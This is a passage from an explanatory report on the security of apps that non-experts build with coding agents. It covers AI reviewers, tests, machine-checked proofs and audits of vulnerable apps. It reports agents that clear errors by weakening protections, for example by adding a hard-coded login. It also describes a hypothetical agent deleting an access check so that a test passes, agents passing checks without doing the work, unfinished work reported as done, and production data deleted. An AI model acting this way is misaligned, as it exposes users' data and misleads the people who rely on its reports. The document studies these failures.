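Zhou and colleagues tested the method with a form of sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise a model more capable than they are and experts then grade the result. In the main test, though, models played both the non-experts and the experts. Each of the 37 cases had a target document that an LLM had written from information about a real website. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, played a non-expert who wanted what the document described, and another model graded each new document by the share of the target requirements it satisfied. The only human user, a hired non-expert, worked through 10 cases and produced documents that also moved closer to the target as the questioning went on.

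| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no questions | Free conversation | Tree of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The paper's claimed 54% improvement is the relative gain in the last row, from 0.359 to 0.554, for one model over the weaker of two alternatives. On the same measure, the tree beat free conversation by 33% for GPT-5 and 9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It beat Claude's coding tool, which asked no questions, by only 3.5%. Even the best documents failed to satisfy about a third of the requirements.

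Real users may also be harder to help than simulated ones. Zhou and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1's answers with those of human annotators on 272 samples and found 68% agreement, close to the 72% agreement among the annotators. But Wang and colleagues warn that models prompted to act like humans are too uniform and too cooperative, whereas real users change their minds and don't always put their expectations into words. The simulated user could also consult a detailed target, while the therapist has only a rough idea. When the hired non-expert specified a tool for monitoring website speed, the model recommended answers to three questions, and the non-expert simply accepted two of them. This may have been sensible, but the model in effect made those decisions.

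Zhou and colleagues also trained the questioning model using only the reactions of simulated users, penalizing it when a user answered that they did not care. The average score rose slightly, from 0.616 to 0.629, when GPT-5 wrote the documents. This penalty could backfire for someone like the therapist. She might well say she does not care how the server handles requests, and a model that learned to avoid the subject would seem more helpful to her but leave the flaw in place.

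The method's main limitation is that it improves what users ask for without checking the code they get. Zhou and colleagues had a coding agent build websites from the documents. A model scored how well the websites matched the target requirements, giving 0.656 with the tree and 0.338 without any questioning. Human judges also scored the tree's websites higher. Better requirements therefore seem to produce software closer to what the user wants, at least in the features a grader looks for. One generated document for a university website requires strict control over access to users' personal information. With a similar line in her document, the therapist would be asking the agent to add the missing check, but she would still have no evidence that it had done so. Zhou and colleagues say the method is not intended for safety-critical uses, and they warn that it may amplify an early misunderstanding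 as preferences accumulate.

### What a non-expert could copy from professional developers

Professional developers use many controls besides reading code. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 experienced developers work with agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 more between August and October 2025. Eleven of the 13 controlled the design by writing a plan or revising one the agent had drafted. They also gave the agent little to do at a time, with a median of 1.8 steps per prompt. Two developers with plans of 70 or more steps never let the agent carry out more than six at once. Developers also ran tests, tried the interface by hand and used version control, which stores earlier states of the code, to undo mistakes.

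Nine of the 13 developers, all working within their own expertise, carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three others, on unfamiliar tasks, specified what they wanted, let the agent lead the coding and did not necessarily read the result. But they watched its decisions with suspicion. Two refused to let it install certain software packages, and another tracked down misbehaving code with a debugger, a tool for examining a program as it runs.

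These three show that a person can supervise unread code with some care, but they were experienced developers who understood software in general. In the survey, 65 of the 99 respondents said their existing expertise was critical to using agents well. Huang and colleagues also cite a laboratory study in which non-programmers were less successful at prompting than even novice programmers.

The therapist could still copy several of these habits. She could ask for a plan in plain language, request one change at a time, try each change before asking for the next, and keep earlier versions to go back to. These habits would limit the damage from a bad change and help her trace visible faults, but they would not expose a check missing from the first version. Approving a plan would help only if the plan covered who may read which records, or if she noticed that it did not. She cannot read the changes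 or use a debugger, and she would have little basis for refusing a package.

Coding tools could make some of this easier. Wang and colleagues propose that agents stop at meaningful decision points instead of leaving users to accept or reject finished work. They also want agents to offer evidence that suits the person judging it, such as a short summary of how a data-processing program treated missing values. The therapist might get a table of who can open each kind of record, and she could spot a mistake in it immediately. But if the agent wrote the table from its own understanding of the app, the table could show that clients can open only their own notes even though the server sends those notes to anyone.

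Huang and colleagues did not measure the quality of the software these developers produced, so their study is evidence of what professionals do, not of how much each habit helps. They also recruited survey respondents from AI projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, expecting to find enthusiasts there. Even so, eight respondents considered agents unsuitable for high-stakes or privacy-sensitive tasks, and none considered them suitable.

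Some published advice covers people who know little about the technology they use. For low-risk work, IT Revolution's *Vibe Coding Audio Supplement* (2025) recommends that they let the AI write some tests and then check that the overall results look right. For high-risk work, it recommends that they test thoroughly from the outside, spot-check the code and have AI inspect the rest closely. The therapist's app is high-risk, but she cannot spot-check its code, so if she followed this advice without hiring anyone, AI would have to inspect all of it.

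## The case for leaving review to tests, proofs and other AI systems

Some researchers would have machines inspect most software, even at companies with many programmers. Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that human review is no longer necessary to produce good software.

### The argument against human review

Monperrus makes three claims. He acknowledges that he presents no new experiment, so his conclusions are only as strong as the studies he cites and his own reasoning.

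He first claims that agents can serve every purpose of code review more cheaply than people can. Those purposes are finding defects, enforcing a consistent style, sharing knowledge within a team and keeping track of how its software is changing. His evidence on defects includes studies in which AI reviewers wrote comments about as good as those of trained people. He also cites SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems reported in open-source Python projects, where the share that AI systems solved rose from under 2% to over 70% in roughly two years. But each benchmark task starts with somebody's description of the problem, and a reviewer has to find problems that nobody has described. He argues that agents can share knowledge by writing explanations and summaries whenever a change is merged, but he cites no measurement of whether a team learns as much from these as from human review, and he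 concedes that it may lose useful conversations.

His second claim is that requiring a human to approve AI-written code is a dead end, because people cannot keep up and their approval means little anyway. The first reason has good support, including evidence from the company where each reviewer's load doubled and many more changes went through without comment. The second rests mostly on reasoning. He expects people to approve AI-written code without real scrutiny because it looks right, passes the tests and is tiring to read carefully. The paper he cites for this dates from 2015, long before coding agents. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, 2026) offers newer, partial support, reporting that reviewers reacted more neutrally or positively to AI-written pull requests than to human ones, although the AI code was more repetitive. A friendly tone does not prove a careless review, though, and at the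 company with the doubling target, people commented slightly more on AI-written changes than on comparable human ones.

The third claim is that human review is no longer worth the time it takes. Developers at large organizations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on it, and a change often waits more than a day for a response. Monperrus reasons that as agents catch more defects, fewer are left for people to find, while people's time costs as much as ever. He asserts that the cost already exceeds the benefit, but showing this would require a count of the defects that people still catch after an agent has reviewed the code, which he does not give.

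He would keep human reviewers for high-risk changes, new designs, regulated code that a named person must answer for, and changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen. The therapist's app seems to belong on this list, since it stores health notes and nobody told the agent who may read them. Other proposals keep a human reviewer for ordinary changes too. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes that an automated reviewer remove simple errors before a person inspects the change closely.

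All of these exceptions assume that an expert is available, and the therapist has none. An AI reviewer at a software company has to do about as well as a good programmer before it can replace one, but hers only has to be better than no review. That makes AI review easier to defend in her case, as long as she does not mistake its approval for proof that the app is safe.

### What AI reviewers catch

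In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family to criticize code. It caught more deliberately inserted bugs than paid human reviewers did, and on naturally occurring errors raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. It also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

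By late 2025, OpenAI was running an AI reviewer on every pull request in its internal projects. One of the reviewer's developers described the work in a talk, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025). She wants people's ability to verify code to grow as fast as AI's ability to produce it. Otherwise, people enter what she calls the "oh no zone", where nobody has reliable control.

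Her team found that the reviewer did much better with access to the whole project than with the change alone. The booking app suggests why. A change that fetches a client's record looks complete by itself, but only a reviewer who can see the rest of the app can tell whether another part checks who is requesting it.

The team also had to decide how much the reviewer should report. When they asked GPT-5 for every possible problem, it raised many false alarms, and when they asked only for serious ones, it missed more. Trębacz thinks a comment is worth making if the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the time needed to check it and the harm it does if it is wrong. Checking can take even experts a long time. Several times, she has dismissed a comment on her own code and then found, after an hour's work, that the AI was right. The therapist could not check such a comment at all and would have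 to pass it back to the agent.

Over 80% of developers' reactions to the reviewer's comments at OpenAI were positive. But Trębacz had already seen people start to treat its approval as a guarantee that code was safe to release, though she said this was not yet a prominent problem. The share of positive reactions doesn't show whether that reliance is justified, because developers can react only to the comments they receive, not to the defects the reviewer missed.

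An AI reviewer can make mostly useful comments and still miss most bugs. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, took 174 known bugs in open-source Python projects, traced each to the pull request that had introduced it and gave that pull request to AI reviewers. The best systems found about a third of the bugs. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, found 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful. A team that judged it by its comments would greatly overestimate its ability to find bugs. Pereira and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should assist people and should not decide what to merge.

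The test was hard. All these bugs had got into the projects, so anyone who reviewed the changes at the time presumably missed them too. The strongest model tested was GPT-5.2, which is no longer among the leading models, and the reviewers did not run the code.

Newer models with better tools still miss many errors. In Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, three Claude models from Anthropic each reviewed 90 AI-written changes to Django, a framework for building websites. The models could read the whole project and write and run their own tests. All 90 had passed a benchmark's original tests, but stricter tests and a later recheck showed that 55 of the changes were wrong. Each model reviewed every change at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before it answers.

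| Model | Wrong changes accepted, low effort | Medium effort | High effort | Correct changes rejected, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | 2 of 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | 3 of 35 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | 4 of 35 |

The reviewers rarely raised false alarms, but even the best setting let 45% of the wrong changes through. Shen and colleagues estimate that one in six Django changes that pass the usual tests is wrong. At that rate, review by Opus at high effort still raises the share of accepted changes that are correct from 83% to 91%. That is a good return on about 12 cents a review, but roughly one accepted change in eleven is still wrong.

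The real miss rate may be lower. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the stricter test may check for something that was not in the original request, so accepting some of them may have been reasonable. Two of the three authors work for Trust My Bot, whose software has an AI review every change, though their results are unfavorable to such products.

The models were instructed to reject a change only if it failed a requirement or had a functional defect that mattered, and to treat security remarks as mere feedback. A reviewer with these instructions could notice that the therapist's app lacks an access check, mention it and still approve the app.

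### Several reviewers with the same blind spot

If one AI reviewer misses too many defects, the user could add a second. Monperrus recommends several independent agents, possibly built on different models, all of which must approve a change. Another agent helps only if it catches defects the others miss.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each AI reviewer misses 20% of defects. If their misses are independent, two reviewers together miss 20% of 20%, which is 4%, and three miss 0.8%. Now suppose that 10% of all defects are invisible to every model in the same family. Each reviewer still misses 20% overall, so among the other 90% of defects it misses one in nine. The share that $n$ reviewers all miss is then

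$$M_n = 0.10 + 0.90 \times \left(\frac{1}{9}\right)^n$$

| Number of reviewers | Defects missed if misses are independent | Defects missed if 10% are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |

Out of 1,000 defects, three independent reviewers would leave 8 undetected, and three reviewers with the shared blind spot would leave about 101. Adding more models from that family could never bring the number of undetected defects below 100. The therapist could not tell which kind of reviewers she had, because she would see three approvals either way.

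A reviewer from an unrelated model family would help much more. If its misses were independent of the first reviewer's, the two together would miss 4%. But models from different companies may have learned from much of the same public code, so they may still miss the same problems.

Nobody has measured how large the shared blind spot is in practice, but there are signs that it exists. When Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of the Opus reviews at high effort, no verdict changed, so asking the same model again may achieve little. They also reviewed three changes that they had mistakenly left out of the main sample. All three models accepted all three changes at every effort setting, although two of the changes were wrong. These are only a few changes of one unusual kind, but if the nine combinations of model and effort had missed defects independently, at the rates in the table above, a wrong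 change would have got past all nine less than 1% of the time.

Developers often have the same product write and review their code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found 248,641 AI-written pull requests with at least one AI review, and in 208,145 of them the same product wrote and reviewed the code. This does not show how often the same model did both, since one product can use several models and two products can share one. Trębacz said that OpenAI's code writer and reviewer were part of the same model, and listed this as a risk. Monperrus also recognizes the problem and suggests having models that specialize in security do the security review.

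### Tests that repeat the mistake

Tests run the program and compare its result with an expected one, which makes them seem more objective than reviewers. But somebody has to choose the expected result, and an AI that writes tests often takes it from the code being tested.

In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked 11 language models to write tests, sometimes showing them a correct program and sometimes a faulty one. On simple exercises, the tests detected 87.4% of bugs when the models had seen correct code and 75.0% when they had seen faulty code. On 41 examples from real projects, the figures were 13.5% and 7.1%.

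An agent working on the booking app might read the server's code, see that it returns any record a browser requests, and write a test that requests record 43 and passes if the server returns it. If a programmer later added the missing access check, the test would fail, and the agent might remove the check to make the test pass again.

The models in that study are old, and current ones would probably score much better, but the mechanism would still apply whenever an AI infers what the program should do from the existing code. A description of the intended behaviour in ordinary language, which the therapist can supply, improved bug detection by 34%. The models were also misled less easily by their own faulty code than by other faulty code, which is a little reassuring for people who use one agent to write both the program and its tests.

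An agent can avoid copying the code's mistakes into the tests by writing them from a specification before any code exists. Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) did this in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* and still got misleading results. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to recreate ten standard Linux programs from their manuals. One agent turned each manual into a checklist and a set of tests, and other agents designed, wrote and audited the program, under human supervision.

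One of the programs was make, which developers use to build software from source code. The AI version passed all the tests the agents had generated and went through more than 20 audits, yet at first it could build little beyond a simple program. The researchers discovered this only when they tried it on real software, including the Linux kernel and 17 other packages. Repairing it took about another week.

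The AI-written version of less, a program for viewing text, had 11 options that it accepted and then ignored. These faults remained after four audits and a set of 1,221 tests, of which 1,217 passed. Some of the tests checked only that the program accepted an option, not that the option did anything.

The audits could also report faults that did not exist. After one such report about grep, a program that searches text, an agent changed behaviour that was already correct. The next audit checked the manual and reversed the change. Shafique and colleagues conclude that an agent's claim to have finished something should be treated as a hypothesis until somebody has checked it.

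Still, the finished programs did better than the established human-written versions in fuzz testing, in which the researchers ran both on large amounts of random input and counted crashes and hangs. They found 5 failures in the AI versions and 19 in the human ones. AI-written software can therefore be more robust than well-used human software, at least when experienced people direct the work. But this kind of fuzz testing would not expose the therapist's problem, because her server doesn't crash when Ben requests another client's record and it sends him the record.

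Building real software tested `make` independently of how the agents had interpreted the manual. The booking app needs an equally independent check, but ordinary use cannot provide one because honest clients never send the request that exposes the leak.

### What a proof establishes

A test covers only the inputs that somebody tried. A machine-checked proof covers all of them. The programmer, or an agent, states what a piece of code must do in a precise logical language, and a program called a prover tries to show that the code always does it. If $P(x)$ means that an input $x$ is allowed and $Q(x, f(x))$ means that the code's result for that input is acceptable, the prover has to establish that

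$$\text{for every } x:\quad P(x) \Rightarrow Q(x, f(x))$$

The prover breaks this into many small statements, called proof obligations. One might be that the program never tries to read the 41st item in a list of 40.

Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, used AI agents to write security software, including encryption routines and programs for secure communication. The agents wrote it in SPARK, a form of the Ada programming language designed for proving that code meets its specification. A person chose the general direction and reviewed the work but wrote none of its code or proofs. The prover established 49,280 proof obligations across the whole collection, which also includes one component that a human wrote.

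For all of this code, the proofs ruled out certain run-time errors, such as reading past the end of a list, producing a number too large to store or using a value before setting it. Attackers often exploit such errors. For a few components, including some standard encryption routines, the prover also showed that the code computes the right result according to a mathematical model. The communication programs had no such proof, nor any proof that their overall design was secure.

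Two faults show what was left uncovered. One was in the agent's code for FrodoKEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys that is designed to resist attack by quantum computers and comes in several sizes. The encoder packed two bits of a message into each number, which is right only for the smallest size. Every proof still succeeded, because the code never read past the end of a list or overflowed. The code also passed the official test values for the smallest size, and only those for the larger sizes revealed the fault.

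The other fault was in SSH, a protocol for logging in securely to another computer. Each side calculates its encryption keys by joining several values in a fixed order and feeding the result to a hash function, which turns it into a short code. In the notation below, $\Vert$ means "joined to".

$$\text{Standard: } \mathrm{HASH}(K \Vert H \Vert X \Vert \text{session id})$$

$$\text{Agent's version: } \mathrm{HASH}(K \Vert X \Vert H \Vert \text{session id})$$

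The agent had swapped $H$ and $X$. All the proofs succeeded because nobody had stated the correct order as something to prove. The opening exchange between the two computers also worked, since it does not use the resulting keys. The fault appeared with the first encrypted message to OpenSSH, a widely used program written by other people. A test between two copies of the agent's program would have missed it, because both would have made the same swap.

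Better proof technology would not have caught either fault without a better specification. The agents wrote most of the specifications, and a person reviewed them. Some properties are also hard to specify in this way. An encryption routine can give the right answer and still reveal a secret through how long it takes to run, so Philipp checked timing with separate measuring tools. The proofs also depend on the compiler translating the code correctly, and they do not cover the internal workings of the parts that handle network connections. Agents can sometimes pass a check without doing the work it is meant to verify, so a person also has to look at how they passed it.

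AI could make proofs of software much more common. Philipp reports that a junior developer needed about six weeks to write and prove a comparable version of FrodoKEM, while doing the work with agents took about six hours of human supervision. He estimates that agents reduced the human time by a factor of 20 to 40, but calls this single comparison only illustrative.

A proof could in principle rule out the leak in the booking app. The specification would say that if the server sends record $r$ to person $u$, then $u$ must be the client in that record or the therapist:

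$$\text{sends}(u, r) \Rightarrow u = \text{client}(r) \ \text{or}\ u = \text{therapist}$$

This covers every record number and every person, so Ben could not get round it by trying record 44. But if the prover checked only for run-time errors, the leaking server would pass, because sending record 43 to Ben involves no overflow and no missing list item. To catch the leak, somebody would have to think of putting the line above in the specification.

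### What the therapist still has to judge

Suppose her app-building service provides the AI review, the tests and the proof, and shows her a green tick for each. She cannot repeat any of these checks, but she can ask what they covered.

The review may have covered the whole app or only the calendar added last week. The ticks can be doubted for the same reasons as the healthcare operator's monitors.

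She also has to know what specification the checks used and who wrote it. If it requires only that clients can log in, book and leave notes, the leaking app satisfies it, and all three ticks are accurate. If one agent expanded her short request into a specification and then wrote the code and the tests from it, the same requirement can be missing from the specification, the code and the tests. Another model reviewing the code against that specification would not find the omission by checking the stated requirements, although it might notice the danger anyway.

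Monperrus expects developers to spend more of their time stating requirements precisely, and Philipp thinks the hard part of an engineer's work will be writing specifications and comparing them with the relevant standard. Both have trained engineers in mind. Philipp's supervisor could compare the SSH program with a published document that gives the order of the values, but the therapist has no such document for a booking site.

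The therapist can say who may read a client's notes, but she is unlikely to know whether the server should limit how many records a person can request per minute, or whether old backups need the same protection as the live data. For engineers, Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish specifications that a machine can check directly. If a professional body or a regulator did the same for small businesses that keep client records, the therapist could have her app checked against requirements that neither she nor the agent had written. She would only need to judge whether the requirements suited a practice like hers.

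## How many flaws reach users in code nobody read

The therapist's booking app is a made-up example. To measure how often real vibe-coded apps have similar flaws, researchers must examine the code of a representative sample of published apps and confirm that an attacker could exploit the suspected flaws. One research team has done this, and security firms have collected rougher figures by scanning apps from the outside.

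### An audit of 200 published apps

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, searched GitHub for traces that two popular tools leave in a project. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps its settings in a folder named after it, and Lovable writes its name into the web pages it makes. The researchers found 74,800 projects and kept 38,078 after removing tutorials, very small projects and projects with hardly any documentation.

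They then had to separate vibe-coded apps from those where AI had merely helped. Coding agents usually sign the changes they save, so the researchers could count the AI's changes. They kept an app only if an AI had saved its first version, made at least 90% of all saved changes and written at least 90% of the lines. This left 9,041 apps. A typical one had about 8,250 lines of code and a recorded history of just over eight days. Nearly all were web apps, and 984 of these were running at a public address. The team drew 200 of those 984 at random.

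Claude Code, running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and GitHub Copilot, running OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, each audited every app twice, using a different published set of security instructions each time. The reports overlapped heavily and contained many false alarms. With help from AI, the researchers merged the duplicates and dropped flaws that AI had not introduced. Another agent then traced whether an outsider's input could reach the faulty code, and tried to build a harmless request that would trigger the flaw in the live app. Finally, two of the researchers with security expertise separately inspected the code and website for each remaining case, and kept it only if both judged it exploitable.

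| Stage of the audit | Reports or flaws left |
|---|---|
| Raw reports from the four audits | 11,150 |
| After merging duplicates and dropping flaws that AI had not introduced | 2,125 |
| After an agent tested whether an attacker could exploit each one | 1,287 |
| After two researchers reviewed each one | 1,186 |

These numbers partly support the people who want AI to do the reviewing. The human experts rejected only 101 of the 1,287 flaws that reached them, so about 92% of the reports were correct by that stage. The auditing agents were much like the tools that had built the apps, so in many cases a useful check was available but nobody ran it or acted on it. But a non-expert who ran only the first stage would have received about 56 warnings per app for about six real flaws, with no way to tell which to take seriously.

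The audit could also have missed flaws, which would make the apps look safer than they are. Deng and colleagues tested for this in two ways. Two security researchers who had not helped design the audit examined 20 of the projects without seeing the AI reports, and they found nothing that the reports had missed. Suppose the audit had overlooked something that these experts could find in a share $p$ of all apps. The chance of seeing no such app among 20 would be

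$$(1-p)^{20}$$

This falls to 5% when $p$ is about 14%, so the researchers estimate a miss rate below 15%. That estimate limits the share of apps with an overlooked flaw, which is different from the share of flaws overlooked, and it leaves out anything the human experts also missed. The second test used Juice Shop, a practice website with deliberate security holes, where the audit found 95.7% of the known flaws. That figure may be too high a guide to performance on new code, because some of the flaws were public before the models' training ended and the models may have already seen them.

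Of the 200 apps, 182 (91.0%) had at least one confirmed flaw. For a random sample of this size, the margin of error is about four percentage points. A single minor flaw was enough for an app to be counted, but most of the flaws were serious. The researchers rated 18.47% of the 1,186 flaws as critical, 47.30% as high and only 9.36% as low. The typical vulnerable app had six flaws. Larger apps had more flaws but fewer per line of code. The 15 smallest apps, with up to 5,000 lines each, averaged about two flaws, and the 24 largest averaged about twelve.

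The most common kind of flaw was broken access control, the same kind as the therapist's. It accounted for 339 of the 1,186 flaws and affected 64% of the apps. About four in five of these flaws were critical or high severity, and 261 were in the code that runs on the server, where her missing line belongs. Just over half of the apps had an injection flaw, which lets an attacker slip commands into something the program treats as ordinary data, such as a name typed into a form. About half had faulty login checks.

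One of the live apps the researchers describe was a platform for a healthcare provider. Broken access control exposed a large amount of customer information, and another flaw would have given an attacker full control of the app's server.

### How the flaws got in

For each flaw, two of the researchers separately read the faulty code, the surrounding comments and the change history, and recorded how the flaw seemed to have arisen. Their labels agreed closely. After discussion, they settled on eight failure modes, which they traced to three weaknesses: agents lose track of security requirements, they put a working demonstration ahead of a safe one, or neither the agent nor the user recognizes what security requires.

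| Failure mode | What happens | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete change propagation | The agent adds a protection in one place but not in others that need it | 110 | 9.3% |
| Forgotten obligations | The agent marks a security task for later and nobody returns to it | 50 | 4.2% |
| Demo-oriented design | The agent builds in an unsafe shortcut that is good enough for a demonstration | 174 | 14.7% |
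| Function-fix side effects | The agent clears a visible error by weakening a protection | 100 | 8.4% |
| Insecure instructions | The agent faithfully carries out an unsafe request | 9 | 0.8% |
| Hallucination | The agent relies on a security feature that does not exist or does not work as it assumes | 13 | 1.1% |
| Hidden security rules | The code breaks a necessary rule that nobody stated | 658 | 55.5% |
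| User-dependent security | The app is safe only if the user takes a further step, such as keeping a file private | 72 | 6.1% |

In one app with a forgotten obligation, the sign-in code looked up users by email address and logged them in without checking a password. A comment in the code was a reminder to add the check once the database could store passwords, but nobody did, so anyone who knew a user's email address could log in as that user. The therapist would probably have caught this flaw, because she tries logging in with a wrong password. Nine in ten flaws of this type were of critical or high severity, so a little testing by a non-expert can prevent real harm.

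In one app, login kept failing because of an error in the authentication service. The agent got round the error by adding a second way to log in, with a username and password written into the code. The user saw the login failures stop, but testing would not have revealed the flaw that the fix had created.

In a third app, the agent wrote a check that rejected requests without a valid key and applied it to a new part of the program, but left eleven older functions open to anyone. The new code was correct, so a reviewer who read only the latest change would have had no reason to object.

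A hallucination in another project left secrets without effective encryption. The agent had called an encryption function that does not exist in the library it was using. A mistake like this usually breaks the program and somebody fixes it, but here the error-handling code kept the program running. Hallucinations account for only 13 flaws, and Deng and colleagues think this is partly because the ones that break something visible are fixed before an app goes live.

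More than half of all the flaws broke rules that nobody had stated. The rules include scrambling passwords before storing them, checking what people type before using it, and having the server rather than the browser decide what each user may do. Trained developers follow these rules routinely and would hardly think to mention them in a request to a colleague. The app usually looks the same without them, so a non-expert relies on the agent to apply them unasked.

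The 55.5% is imprecise because the researchers studied the contents of the projects, which did not include most of the users' conversations with the agents. They note that they could count an insecure instruction only if it survived in the project's files or comments. Some of the 658 flaws may therefore come from bad instructions, or from rules that a user stated and the agent ignored. Unstated rules would still be the largest group unless such cases were very common.

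### Who built the audited apps

The 91% is a rate for apps that AI wrote, whether or not the people supervising it were experts. Projects qualified if an AI had signed 90% of the changes, which shows who wrote the code but not who supervised it. Karpathy, the therapist and a careful engineer who reads every line before accepting it could all have produced qualifying projects.

Deng and colleagues analysed Claude Code and Lovable projects separately and found that vulnerabilities were about equally widespread in both, with similar causes. Claude Code is mainly a command-line program, so its users are more likely to be programmers, whereas Lovable is marketed to people who have never written code. The result is slight evidence that knowing how to program does not make an app much safer if nobody reads its code. But the researchers did not measure anyone's skill, and Lovable users who publish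 their code on GitHub may be more technical than most.

The sample also contains only open-source projects. Private business apps may have fewer flaws because their owners have more to lose, or more because outsiders cannot read the code and point out mistakes. The researchers excluded the smallest projects, so the figures do not apply to apps as small as a birthday quiz. They also did not check how many people used each app or whether anyone had attacked it, and a flaw in an app with no users may expose nobody.

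### Data that strangers could fetch

Most field evidence is about finished apps that expose data to strangers, though agents have sometimes caused harm while working, such as by deleting production data.

Many Lovable apps keep their data in Supabase, an online database service. Row-level security protects that data with rules about which rows each person may read or change. If the rules are missing or too loose, a stranger can bypass the login page and request the data directly. In May 2025 this problem was listed as CVE-2025-48757 in CVE, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. According to the entry, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), attackers could read or write to arbitrary database tables of sites generated with Lovable up to mid-April 2025, without logging in. Its severity score is 9.3 out of 10.

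The scan associated with this entry found that 170 of 1,645 Lovable apps, about one in ten, had databases that anyone on the internet could read. Intruder reports these numbers second-hand, with a social media post as its only source.

The entry also notes that Lovable disputes it, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the data in their app. A spokesperson repeated this position to Wired in 2026, saying that how an app is configured is "ultimately the creator's responsibility", as quoted in Futurism's *Vibe Coded Apps Are Spilling Users' Personal Information*. This may be a sound reading of the contract, but the therapist does not know that row-level security exists. Deng and colleagues call the general problem a mismatch between responsibility and capability, because the agent makes most of the technical decisions and the user must answer for them.

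A much larger scan suggests that the problem outlasted the 2025 disclosure. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) describes a scan by Crissy Field, a Hamburg security firm, and the newspaper Handelsblatt. The firm found 159,041 Lovable projects in a public web archive, dating from December 2025 to September 2026, and examined the 34,545 that used Supabase. Of these, 24,664 returned database records on a first visit without a login. Many of those records could be harmless, such as product listings in an online shop, but in 7,403 cases they included email addresses. The exposed data also included more than 80,000 profiles from a forum and more than 200,000 chat messages.

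An email address is only a rough sign of a leak, because businesses publish their own contact details. *Lovable AI Data Leak* (Ganglani, 2026) gives a lower count from the same analysis, about 4,000 leaking apps. Depending on which count is closer, between 12% and 21% of the projects with a Supabase database were exposing data they should not have. The earlier scan found 10%, but the two scans used different samples and probably different tests, so the higher figure is not evidence that Lovable apps have become less secure.

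The best-known scan is by Red Access, an Israeli security company. Press accounts agree that it found about 380,000 publicly accessible web assets made with services such as Lovable, Replit and Base44, but they conflict on how many exposed sensitive data. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that about 5,000 contained sensitive corporate data. Futurism reports that 5,000 apps had virtually no security and that 40% exposed sensitive information, but it is unclear 40% of what. TechTarget's *Research shows the vibe coding security crisis CIOs can't ignore* reports that the 5,000 were the apps built for corporate purposes, and that 40% of them held sensitive data without basic security controls. The Hacker News (2026), which links to the company's own report, likewise reports more than 2,000 sensitive apps among roughly 5,000 that looked corporate. This version is probably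 correct, since 40% of 5,000 is 2,000.

More than 2,000 apps out of 380,000 is about 0.5%, but this doesn't measure how many vibe-coded apps have a flaw. Red Access was looking for company data, and many of the other assets may have belonged to individuals or held no private data.

Axios checked several of the exposed apps itself and found, among other things, a Brazilian bank's internal financial information and details of active clinical trials in the UK. Red Access also reported a hospital app with summaries of conversations between doctors and patients. The platforms objected that Red Access had withheld the addresses they needed to investigate. Base44 said that the owners of two of the apps had made them public on purpose, and Replit's chief executive pointed out that a public app is supposed to be accessible.

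This objection has some merit, but the researchers told Axios that some of the tools made apps public unless the user changed a setting. A user who does not know about the setting has not really decided to publish anything. She could discover the exposure without technical skill by opening the app's address in a browser where she is not logged in. The same test would not reveal the flaw in the therapist's site, because a stranger would see only the login page.

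| Study | What it examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Code of 200 published open-source apps | 128 with broken access control | 64% |
| Lovable scan, 2025 | 1,645 Lovable apps | 170 with a database anyone could read | 10% |
| Crissy Field | 34,545 Lovable projects that used Supabase | 7,403 that sent strangers records with email addresses | 21% |
| Red Access | About 380,000 web assets | More than 2,000 corporate apps with exposed sensitive data | 0.5% |

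The shares differ so much mainly because the studies looked for different things. Someone who reads the code can find a flaw that only a logged-in client could exploit, while the Crissy Field scan counted what an app sends to a stranger on a first visit. The therapist's app would probably pass such a scan, so the outside scans are better read as minimum figures for broken access control in the apps they covered.

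Escape.tech, another security company, found a rate closer to the code audit's. TechTarget reports that Escape.tech found more than 2,000 critical vulnerabilities in 1,400 vibe-coded apps, or about 1.4 per app, compared with 1.1 in the 200-app audit. The two counts may use different definitions of "critical", and Escape.tech, Red Access and Crissy Field all work in an industry that is paid to find flaws like these.

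### Counting flaws that people have already reported

The *Vibe Security Radar*, from Georgia Tech's Systems Software and Security Lab, searches published security advisories for evidence that an AI tool wrote the faulty code. By 24 March 2026 it had scanned 46,831 advisories and listed 78 vulnerabilities with such evidence since May 2025, 43 of them critical or high severity. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports 6 in January 2026, 15 in February and at least 35 in March.

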